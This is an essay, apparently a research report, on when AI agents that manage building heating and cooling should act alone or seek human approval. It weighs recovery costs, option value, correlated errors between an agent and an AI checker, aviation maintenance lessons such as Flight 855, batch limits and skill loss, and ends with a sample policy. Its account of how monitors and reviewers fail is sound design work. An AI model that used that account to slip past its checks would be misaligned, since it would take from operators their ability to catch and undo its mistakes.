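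*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule of this kind. The agent asks for approval if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the action would exceed a spending limit. With a 95% confidence threshold, the change to controller D would pass all three tests because the agent is right 98% of the time, technicians can reverse the change, and sending it costs a fraction of a cent.

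### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of calculating when software should ask the user is much older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value for the user.

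Suppose that opening the calendar saves 30 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 10 if not, and that a question always takes 5 seconds. If *p* is now the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected savings in seconds are:

acting: 30*p* − 10·(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10

asking: 30*p* − 5

doing nothing: 0

The program should do nothing if *p* is below 17%, ask between 17% and 50%, and act above 50%. Horvitz points out that these thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting should be higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

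Horvitz includes doing nothing as an option, which the recovery rule leaves out. If correcting controller D's settings were worth only $15, the agent shouldn't do it even with approval, because the review and the remaining mistakes cost $20 on average. But the recovery rule allows for a reviewer who misses errors and for mistakes that take more than closing a window to undo. Horvitz mentions "costly undoing" only as a reason to do less when the program is unsure.

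He also notes that a threshold set by hand implies a set of values, even if nobody has written them down. With a $10 review that catches 80% of errors, a 95% confidence threshold makes sense only if a mistake costs $250 to undo. A company that uses 95% for everything is therefore acting as if restoring C costs ten times what it really does, and restoring D a tenth.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this approach to agents built on language models. Its formula subtracts separate costs for interrupting the user, asking a question, carrying out a wrong action or rolling it back, and intruding on privacy. Recovery cost is therefore included, but in the same term as the other costs of a wrong action.

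### The value of keeping an option open

Sometimes neither the agent nor the reviewer knows enough yet, but both will know more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for decisions about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An owner can permanently develop land now or wait until the second period, when the owner will know how much the undeveloped land is worth. An analyst who replaces that unknown value with today's estimate of its average undervalues waiting, because an owner who waits can choose after learning the actual value.

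Suppose an agent proposes to delete a building's old sensor logs. Keeping them for another month costs $10, and keeping them after that costs $200. There is a 20% chance that the insurer will need the logs, in which case they are worth $800. The owner will know within the month whether the insurer needs them.

On average, keeping the logs after the first month is worth 0.2 × $800 − $200 = −$40, so an owner who relied on averages would delete them today. An owner who waits a month will keep the logs only if the insurer needs them, for a gain of $600, and otherwise delete them. The average gain is 0.2 × $600 = $120, or $110 after the first month's storage. The value of being able to choose later is:

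option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices = $120 − $0

Fisher proves that this difference can't be negative. The proof doesn't assume that the owner is averse to risk, so it also applies to a company that cares only about its average costs.

The example of the logs shows a gap in the recovery rule. A reviewer today can't know what the insurer will want, so *q* is close to zero, and the rule would let the agent delete the logs alone. So an agent should also check whether it could wait, or whether a reversible action would be enough, such as moving the logs to cheaper storage.

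In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD names three conditions for waiting to have this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the insurer were never going to answer, a month's delay would just waste $10.

Economists also use "option value" for a related measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed in investment theory. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first measure is the value of what the owner will learn if the option stays open, which is $120 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of keeping the option open, which is $110.

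### Robots that need someone to tidy up

Training a robot carries a recovery cost whenever the robot pushes an object out of its own reach, because a person has to step in. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to undo a task as well as do it. Before each action, the part of the software that undoes the task estimates how well the robot could still return to the start. If the estimate is too low, the robot abandons the attempt and goes back.

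In a small test world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. In a simulated pushing task, the robot eventually did as well as one trained the usual way, with half as many manual resets. If the robot got stuck, it called for help after a fixed number of failed attempts to return. Eysenbach and colleagues say this number should depend on what a manual reset costs.

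*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained robots to recognise when they were stuck and ask for help. On simulated object-handling tasks, the robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) judged fleets of robots by how much they achieved per unit of human time. In its model, a manual reset occupies one person for a set period, and other stuck robots wait until someone is free.

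The problem has persisted with the large pre-trained models that now control robots. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model in simulation and varied how often the software reset the scene. After training with a reset before every task, the model succeeded 65% of the time. With a reset every four tasks it succeeded 37% of the time, and with one every 32 tasks it never succeeded. For another model, adding a reset whenever an object had left the robot's reach raised success from 14% to 64%. This approach also did better than the others when every method had the same number of resets, so when people step in matters as well as how often.

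Two other recent projects give agents more of the work. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write the routine that returns a real robot's workspace to its starting state. People give feedback while the agents develop the routine, and every later attempt reuses it. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), an agent runs the practice loop, which favours tasks the robot has recently failed.

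*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) is the work closest to the recovery rule. A home-built robot arm moved a cube into a tray and back, and software recorded the time, joint movement and human help each attempt took. The robot asked for help only if the cube was out of reach under one rule, and also after two failures in a row under the other.

The second rule used more human time (10.4 seconds per success, against 2.3) and saved no robot time, probably because a failure didn't make the next attempt any worse. Attempts to place the cube in the tray succeeded 62% of the time right after a failed one, compared with 60% overall, so people spent time resetting the cube when the robot's odds hadn't dropped.

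Telrandhe and Sharma then replayed the records using a rule under which the robot asks the person only if the expected gain from asking is worth more than the person's time. Under this rule, the robot would not have asked at any of the ten points where it had a choice. The result is sensible for this robot, but they haven't yet let the rule control the arm, and the comparison covers only five sessions.

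### What if nobody knows *p* and *R*?

The rule needs numbers that most companies don't have. An agent's estimate of *p* may be biased, and *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the agent estimated that it got only 0.3% of settings wrong on controller D, it would act alone, and the company would pay $50 per change instead of $20.

Records of past changes are better evidence, but a strict threshold requires many of them. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.5%, the operator of controller D would need to see about 600 similar changes without an error. Five would be enough for controller C, whose threshold is 50%.

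*R* is just as easy to get wrong. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an undo command doesn't by itself justify autonomy. Besides meeting their conditions for exact restoration, a company would need a tested way to restore the earlier state and protection for later work. A manager who can't confirm all of these shouldn't enter a low figure for *R*.

The agent's ability to correct itself isn't enough to determine *R* either, because it is hard to predict. Duan and colleagues built software that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will recover without help. Depending on the model, the software identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents left uncorrected. An estimate of *R* based on its predictions would have been too low for the rest.

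Ranges are often good enough. Suppose the operator knows only that *p* for controller D lies between 0.5% and 8%, and *R* between $800 and $8,000. The table shows the average saving from a review, *q*·*p*·*R* − *c*.

| | *R* = $800 | *R* = $2,500 | *R* = $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5% | −$6.80 | $0 | $22 |
| *p* = 2% | $2.80 | $30 | $118 |
| *p* = 8% | $41.20 | $150 | $502 |

Asking is right in nearly the whole table. Where it is wrong, it wastes less than $7, and an unnecessary review never wastes more than its own cost. Failing to ask could cost over $500 per change. For controller C, the agent would still act alone even with an 8% error rate and an *R* of $80. The operator can therefore decide both cases without better data.

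If the answer changes within the range and the stakes are higher, someone has to choose how cautious to be. Eysenbach and colleagues faced this choice when their software produced several estimates of whether a robot could get back. The robot could stop if any estimate was too low, if the average was too low, or only if all of them were. They expected that stopping on any low estimate would reduce manual resets but might keep the robot from exploring enough. An agent could likewise ask for a review if any reasonable estimate justified one, but this would mean more requests and might make reviewers less attentive.

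### Rare and very expensive recoveries

As with repair times, an average can hide the few recoveries that make up most of the total. In Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment, one 130-second repair accounted for more than half of the human time under the second rule. Without it, the average would have been about 4 seconds per success instead of 10.4.

Suppose an agent updates the software on a warehouse's freezer controllers and gets one update in a thousand wrong. Of these mistakes, 99% cost $100 to fix, but 1% spoil $400,000 of stock. *R* is then 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $400,000 = $4,099, and the threshold for *p* is 0.3%. The agent's error rate of 0.1% is below that threshold, so it may act alone, even though a single mistake could bankrupt the owner.

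The owner might not know that *R* is so high. There is an 82% chance that the last 20 recoveries included none of the expensive kind. In that case, an owner who estimated *R* from those recoveries would put it at $100 and the threshold at 12.5%.

A company should therefore also set a cap. For example, the agent would have to ask before acting if any plausible recovery could cost more than $50,000, whatever the average. The company should compare the cap with what Canonaco and colleagues call the strong budget, the most that a guaranteed recovery can cost. If that budget has no limit, the action exceeds any cap. A review that misses one error in five is still weak protection against bankruptcy, so the owner might prefer to bar the agent from such updates or to insure the stock.

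Mistakes can also become expensive by spreading, since agents build on their own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share *a* of actions that nobody reviews. If *h* is the harm from one such action on its own and β is how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is:

(1 − *a*)·*c* + *a*·*h*·(1 + β*a*)

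The cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), if this is between 0 and 1. In the book's example, *h* is a third of *c*, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. With a $10 review, that policy costs $7.40 per action, against $7.61 for no review at all, so ignoring the spread would add little to the cost. If β were 3 instead of the example's implied 1.28, the best policy would cost $8.89 per action and no review would cost $13.33. The recovery rule is applied to each action separately, which works only while errors stay contained. Limits on how much an agent can change at once would help to contain them.

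### Losses that have no price

Some people will object to putting a price on recovery at all, because nobody can restore a life or fully repair an injury. Setting *R* very high doesn't solve the problem. At $10 million, the agent could still act alone if its error rate were below one in 800,000. An operator would have to watch more than two million changes without an error to confirm that rate, so in practice it would be a guess.

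A company should instead keep a separate list of prohibitions that apply regardless of the calculated costs and benefits. An agent that manages ventilation might never be allowed to disable a smoke damper or a gas alarm. Ghanem similarly reserves some decisions for people, including disabling a control, changing what the system is supposed to do and accepting the remaining risk. *Proactive Service Agents* also forbids an agent to act on the outside world, whatever the benefit, unless it knows that it has authorisation.

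Prohibitions also have a downside. If a smoke damper's controller fails at night, an agent that isn't allowed to touch the controller can't fix it. That is an argument for having a person on call, and for keeping the list of prohibitions short enough that each entry has a reason.

Even a loss with a known price can go uncounted if someone else pays it. Suppose the cinema bears the $1,700 in lost tickets and the building operator pays only the other $800. If the operator counted only their own costs, they would use a threshold of 1.6% for controller D instead of 0.5%. At an error rate of 1%, they would let the agent act alone, and the cinema would bear most of the losses. *R* should therefore include everyone's losses, though an operator has little reason to count other people's unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

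### When asking takes too long

Asking also has costs beyond the reviewer's time. If waiting for an answer costs *d*, asking first costs *c* + *d* + (1 − *q*)·*p*·*R*, and the agent should act alone if:

*p* < (*c* + *d*)/(*q*·*R*)

Suppose the cinema's cooling is failing on a Saturday evening and the agent wants to correct the settings of controller D. The operator would take an hour to answer, and the cinema would have to refund $60 of tickets in that time. The delay raises the error-rate threshold for asking from 0.5% to 3.5%. At an error rate of 2%, asking now costs $80 on average and acting alone still costs $50, so the agent should act alone.

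The two options cost the same if waiting costs $30, which is what the cinema refunds in half an hour. If the cinema wants a person to keep checking changes to D, it needs someone who answers in less than half an hour. Otherwise the review costs more than it saves, however careful the reviewer is.

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If the operator rejects 5% of correct changes, and each rejection wastes $200 of energy, asking costs an extra $9.80 per request on average. On an ordinary day, when waiting costs nothing, this brings the cost of asking about D to $29.80, still well below the $50 cost of acting alone. If the operator rejected 20% of correct changes, asking would cost $59.20, and the agent should act alone.

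Sometimes nobody can answer in time, for example when an infected computer is sending out stolen data. Ghanem would then let the agent act only within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, and only if the company could undo the action within a tolerable time. The agent may not take an action outside those limits, even if waiting does a lot of harm. A cinema that adopted this policy and left controller D outside the limits would have to put up with a warm hall until someone answered.

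## Which maintenance safeguards could be applied to agents?

A rule that applies to one action at a time, such as the threshold for acting alone, can't stop the same mistake from being repeated on every machine in a building. Maintenance organisations guard against this with other rules about who checks the work, which machines crews may service together and what has to happen before a machine goes back into use.

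### A second person checks the work

In *Requirements for Air Carrier Continuous Airworthiness Program* (1962), the US Federal Aviation Agency reported that investigations of several major accidents had exposed weaknesses in some airlines' maintenance, particularly inspection. It proposed that a second qualified person inspect certain work. Airlines worried that they would need an inspector for every mechanic. The agency replied that only listed work would need a second person, and that a lone mechanic at a small station could release an airplane after any other job.

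The current US rules, in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, keep that design. Each airline must list at least the jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Nobody may inspect their own work. A maintenance manager under pressure to release an airplane can't overrule an inspector, unless that manager is also in charge of inspection. British guidance, the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, allows mechanics to reinspect their own work only in unforeseen circumstances, and failing to assign an inspector to the shift doesn't count as unforeseen.

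A company could list agent actions that are expensive to undo as well as dangerous ones. Inspection would have to happen earlier than at an airline, where an inspector checks finished work while the airplane is still on the ground. Controller B stopped accepting commands as soon as the agent changed its speed, so an inspector would have had to see the command before the agent sent it.

The inspector could be another AI model, which would cost far less than a person but, like a separate recovery agent, might share the first model's blind spots. Ghanem expresses this with two probabilities that vary from one situation to the next: *b*, the chance that the first model makes an error, and *t*, the chance that the checker misses it. The share of actions that go wrong unnoticed is:

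escape rate = mean of *b* × mean of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the situations that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the checker. Suppose an agent gets 2% of settings wrong and a checker misses 20% of the errors that people plant as a test. If the agent's and checker's errors were independent, 0.4% of settings would go wrong unnoticed. If the checker instead misses 60% of the agent's own errors, 1.2% of settings go wrong unnoticed. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 3, for each pair of agent and checker, with a ratio of 1 meaning that their errors are independent.

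In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had different coding agents write the same program and ran the 48 versions that passed an entry test on a million cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Similarly, a checker that reads the same vague request from a building operator could be misled in the same way as the agent it checks. Still, taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a check can be worth having even if it isn't fully independent.

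Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

Using a different model as the checker seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using a different model. If the 56.7% carried over to controller D, whose mistakes cost $2,500, the remaining errors would cost about $22 per change, compared with $20 for review by a person, including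 the reviewer's time.

A checker can also reject too much correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than a reviewer from another model family, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer, and only the outside reviewer improved accuracy significantly.

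Sometimes the best inspector is a deterministic tool rather than a language model. Ghanem points out that such a tool can restore independence for the types of fault it covers. A short script that compared each new transmission speed with the building's network plan would have stopped the command to controller B. The script couldn't have verified the plan itself, so someone who knows the building would still have to check it.

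### Flight 855

In the early hours of 5 May 1983, two mechanics in Miami replaced the master chip detectors in all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011. A chip detector is a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil, and two O-ring seals stop oil from leaking around it. According to the NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011, N334EA, Miami International Airport* (1984), the mechanics normally took detectors with the seals already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three detectors from the stockroom. They were tagged as serviceable but had no seals, and neither mechanic checked for them.

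The airplane left for Nassau that morning with 172 people on board. When one engine lost oil pressure, the crew shut it down and turned back. Then the gauges for the other two engines fell to zero. The crew suspected the gauges were faulty, because the captain put the odds of all three engines running out of oil at "one in millions". Then those two engines failed. The airplane descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed with nobody hurt.

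The captain's odds would have been reasonable if oil leaks in the three engines had been independent. If each engine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, all three would leak on one flight in a billion. But the same omission had affected all of them.

When a US airline services a twin-engine airplane that flies routes far from any suitable airport, it may not work on the same critical system, or a substantially similar one, on both engines in one visit. If it can't avoid this, a different technician must service each engine, or a second qualified person must supervise directly. In either case, someone must test the result. The first version of the rule would have banned work on more than one critical system of any kind in a visit. In the Federal Register (2007), the FAA narrowed it to repeated work on similar systems and gave missing O-rings on several engines as an example of the error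 it wanted to prevent.

On Flight 855, one mechanic serviced two of the engines and a colleague serviced the third, but both made the same assumption about parts from the same shelf, so having a second technician wasn't enough. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same instructions could likewise make the same mistake. It would be safer to stagger the work. If a building has two chillers, the machines that cool its water, the agent could change one and wait until it has run normally for a day before changing the other.

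This works only if the units are separate. Separate engines are easy to identify, but two chillers may depend on one controller, just as PocketOS's ordinary backups sat in the same volume as its live data. Someone has to map such connections first. The units also can't stay on different software versions indefinitely, because mismatched chillers may not work well together.

Before the accident, Eastern's engines of this type had 12 oil-loss incidents in about 20 months, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984). Each time, the airline disciplined or retrained the mechanic, and the FAA's inspector treated the incident as an isolated one. That response would be even worse for agents, since every copy of a model may repeat the mistake. After one failure, a company should pause that kind of change everywhere.

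### When approvals become automatic

Eastern's work card told mechanics to fit new seals, and one of the two mechanics signed for that step, though both believed someone else usually did it. The NTSB found that signing for the step without doing it had become normal practice. Eastern estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, so the 12 known incidents were roughly one in every 8,000 changes. A mechanic who had done 100 changes had only about a 1% chance of having been involved in an incident, so he was unlikely to have learned of the danger from his own experience.

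People who approve an agent's actions face similar odds. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the reviewer sees 49 correct requests for every wrong one, and errors become rarer as the agent improves. Critics of approval rules therefore argue that reviewers will soon approve everything without reading it, and they are probably right when every action needs approval. The remedy is to keep the list of actions that need a check short, which is also what the regulator offered airlines in 1962.

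Making the check hard to do absent-mindedly also helps. After the accident, Eastern packed the seals separately and attached them to the detector's package, so a mechanic would have them in his hand. Someone reviewing an agent's work could look up the correct speed in the network plan before seeing the agent's choice. Ghanem notes that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it.

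### Tests before and after return to service

The mechanics in Miami did test for leaks. The work card gave no duration for the test, so they guessed. One of them turned each engine with its starter for about ten seconds, and they saw no leak. Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to appear and set a minimum test time of 30 seconds.

Under the CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, a maintenance organisation must choose checks that suit the work, and it may need several, such as a visual inspection and a functional test. US airlines that fly twin-engine airplanes far from airports need procedures for testing repairs on the ground and in flight. They can do the flight test with passengers on board, provided the crew completes it before the airplane starts the remote part of its route, so the crew finds out whether the repair worked while it is still easy to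 turn back.

Faults still get through. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Error*, an aviation safety reference, describes a Boeing 767 that diverted to Shannon in April 2022 because an engineer had refitted a chip detector incorrectly. In October 2023, a Boeing 737 left Manchester with the air supply from both engines switched off after maintenance. Neither the release to service nor the crew's checks had caught it.

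An agent should test whether the equipment works, not only whether it accepted the command. A controller can store a new target temperature while its valve stays stuck. To test the heating, the agent could raise the target by two degrees and check whether the room gets warmer.

Before a change that could cut off communication, the controller could save its old settings, then restore them if it receives no confirmation within, say, five minutes. Some network equipment already does this. Controller B would have recovered without a technician if it had worked this way. This safeguard may give an agent's operator a better option than an airline has, since an airplane can't refit its own missing seals.

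Monitoring has to last long enough for faults to appear. In private flying, the extra risk after an inspection fades over about 30 hours, but that figure says nothing about building controls. Suppose that faults in a building appear after six hours on average and that the delay follows an exponential distribution. The share that appears within *w* hours is:

share = 1 − e^(−*w*/6)

Eight hours of monitoring would reveal 74% of the faults, and 24 hours would reveal 98%. But if the agent breaks the heating in June, people might not notice until November. No reasonable waiting period would reveal that fault, so the agent or a technician has to turn the heating on and test it.

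### Batches that crews can restore

The time each job takes limits how much maintenance crews can break. Five crews that each need two hours to service a controller can damage at most 20 in an eight-hour shift. An agent can send a faulty update to hundreds of controllers in a minute. CrowdStrike had no such limit in place when it released its faulty update, and it afterwards promised to release updates of that kind in stages.

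Suppose an update locks 200 controllers, and each takes one crew two hours to restore. Five crews restore five controllers every two hours, so they need 40 rounds, or 80 hours. The first five controllers are out of use for two hours, the next five for four, and the last five for 80. The total downtime in machine-hours is:

5 × (2 + 4 + … + 80) = 5 × 1,640 = 8,200

If 200 crews could start at once, the total would be only 200 × 2 = 400 machine-hours. The labour is the same in both cases, and the other 7,800 hours are spent waiting for a crew. For *n* controllers, *k* crews and *t* hours per repair, if *n* divides evenly among the crews:

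downtime = *n*·*t*·(*n*/*k* + 1)/2

The waiting grows with the square of the batch size, so small batches help a great deal.

| Controllers locked | Time until the last one works | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 hours | 8,200 machine-hours |
| 100 | 40 hours | 2,100 machine-hours |
| 20 | 8 hours | 100 machine-hours |
| 5 | 2 hours | 10 machine-hours |

Each crew can restore four controllers in eight hours, so if the building's owner wants every controller back within that time, a batch can contain at most 20. An agent that stops after one bad batch causes 100 machine-hours of downtime instead of 8,200. The limit helps only if the fault is discovered before the next batch goes out, so it achieves nothing if the agent sends ten batches in ten minutes.

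The total of 8,200 hours is also based on crews working around the clock. If they work eight hours a day from Monday to Friday and the update fails on a Monday morning, the total rises to 27,400 hours, because controllers stay locked through the nights and the weekend. Crews may also be busy with ordinary repairs, so the limit should count only the crews who are free. All agents should share the limit, because three agents that each send a batch of 20 could otherwise lock 60 controllers.

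Small batches also slow the update. With a day of monitoring after each batch, updating 200 controllers takes ten days. If the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using, the owner may prefer to pay for extra crews and move faster.

### Who pays for the recovery?

A US airline that hires a contractor to service its airplanes remains responsible for their condition. If the contractor does poor work, the airline is left with an airplane that can't fly. Under the 1962 proposal, airlines would also remain responsible for inspections they contracted out.

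The equivalent for agents would be to charge the full recovery cost to whoever let the agent act alone. Within one company, the technician's trip to controller B could be charged to the budget of the manager who chose the agent. When outsiders do the recovery work, charging the cost this way requires a contract or a law.

At a hearing about the San Francisco blackout, the city's head of emergency management said that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for stalled Waymo robotaxis, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Her staff had called the company's hotline 31 times, and one of them had waited on hold for 53 minutes. City officials could do little about it because California regulates robotaxis at the state level.

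In April 2026 California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and police may cite companies for their cars' moving violations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, and the state can restrict or suspend the permits of companies that break the rules.

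Pressure on robotaxi companies grew over the summer. In July the federal road safety regulator told them to stop blocking first responders and to make changes by the end of the month (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). A San Francisco supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026), and a congressman introduced a bill for national standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). On 3 October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the state would fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

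These measures give companies a reason to prevent blockages, but a fine is different from a bill for the work of clearing them. If four firefighters spend 15 minutes moving a car, they use one labour-hour, and under a 30-minute threshold the city pays for it. Small fines may also have little effect. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety, says a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he sees some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough. The threat to a company's permit is probably a stronger incentive.

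Charging for recovery also helps with the worry that people will delegate more carelessly once mistakes become easier to undo. Suppose better tools cut the cost of restoring a controller from $1,570 to $800, and the operator responds by letting the agent make 300 unsupervised changes a year instead of 100. At a 2% error rate, the yearly cost of recovery rises from $3,140 to $4,800. This is sensible if the extra changes are worth more than the additional $1,660, but if the tenants pay for the failures, the operator has no reason to check. A monthly limit on the hours that crews spend on the agent's mistakes would also catch a growing total, even when each repair is cheap.

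People may hide mistakes to avoid charges, so a company should charge the department's budget without penalising the employee who reports the fault.

### Can people still do the repair?

All these safeguards depend on crews knowing how to restore a controller. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens such skills. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, and a takeover usually requires more skill than routine work. Operators also get less practice as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else training them on simulators.

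Recent evidence from other kinds of work supports her concern. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the drop. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Technicians also have to diagnose faults when an agent has left a building in an unknown state.

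Aviation has a partial safeguard. US mechanics generally can't use their certificates unless they have worked in the trade for at least six of the previous 24 months. That rule works because airlines still give mechanics plenty of routine jobs. If an agent does all the routine work on a building's controllers, a technician could meet the same requirement without ever restoring a controller by hand.

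The batch limit would also become too high if crews lost skill and repairs slowed. If a repair takes three hours instead of two, each crew can finish only two in an eight-hour shift instead of four, and the largest safe batch falls from 20 to 10. Regular drills would show whether repairs are taking longer. Crews should practise on a spare controller in the workshop, because opening up working equipment could introduce new faults.

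Smith notes that a US government advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended in 2024 that transport planners consider the loss of skills or labour in emergencies. Building managers could similarly ask who would be able to keep a building running for a week if the agent were switched off.

### A sample policy

This policy is for an agent that runs an office building's heating and cooling. All the figures are invented. The error rate and the review are the same as for controllers C and D, so the agent has to ask before doing anything that would cost more than $625 to undo. A set point is a target temperature, and firmware is the software built into a controller.

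| Action | Cost of a mistake | Permission | Limit | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor | Nothing to undo | Act alone | One reading per device per minute, to avoid overloading old networks | None |
| Change a set point | $25 | Act alone between 19°C and 25°C, otherwise ask | 20 rooms an hour; no server rooms or medicine stores | The room temperature moves the right way within 30 minutes |
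| Restart a chiller | $900 if a technician has to come | Ask | One chiller a day, and only while the other is running normally | The water reaches its target temperature within an hour |
| Update firmware | $1,570 per controller, or $31,400 for a batch of 20 | Ask before each batch | One controller first, with a technician on site, then at most 20 per batch; never a unit and its backup together | A script checks the version, settings and response; 24 hours of monitoring before the next batch |

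1. The agent never changes smoke dampers, gas alarms, backups or this policy.
2. Each request for approval states where the equipment is, how many people a mistake would occupy and for how long. For firmware, the reviewer looks up the correct version and settings before seeing the agent's choice.
3. If nobody answers a request within 30 minutes, the agent leaves the equipment as it is and calls the technician on duty.
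4. If a test fails, the agent stops all changes of that kind and calls the technician. It may load the saved settings once, provided nobody has changed anything since.
5. All agents share one batch limit, which is four controllers for each crew that is free that day.
6. The manager who grants the permissions pays for every recovery, including the tenants' losses. If crews spend more than 20 hours in a month on the agent's mistakes, every change needs approval until the manager has reviewed the causes.
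7. Every three months, each crew restores a spare controller by hand. If that takes longer than two hours, the manager lowers the batch limit.
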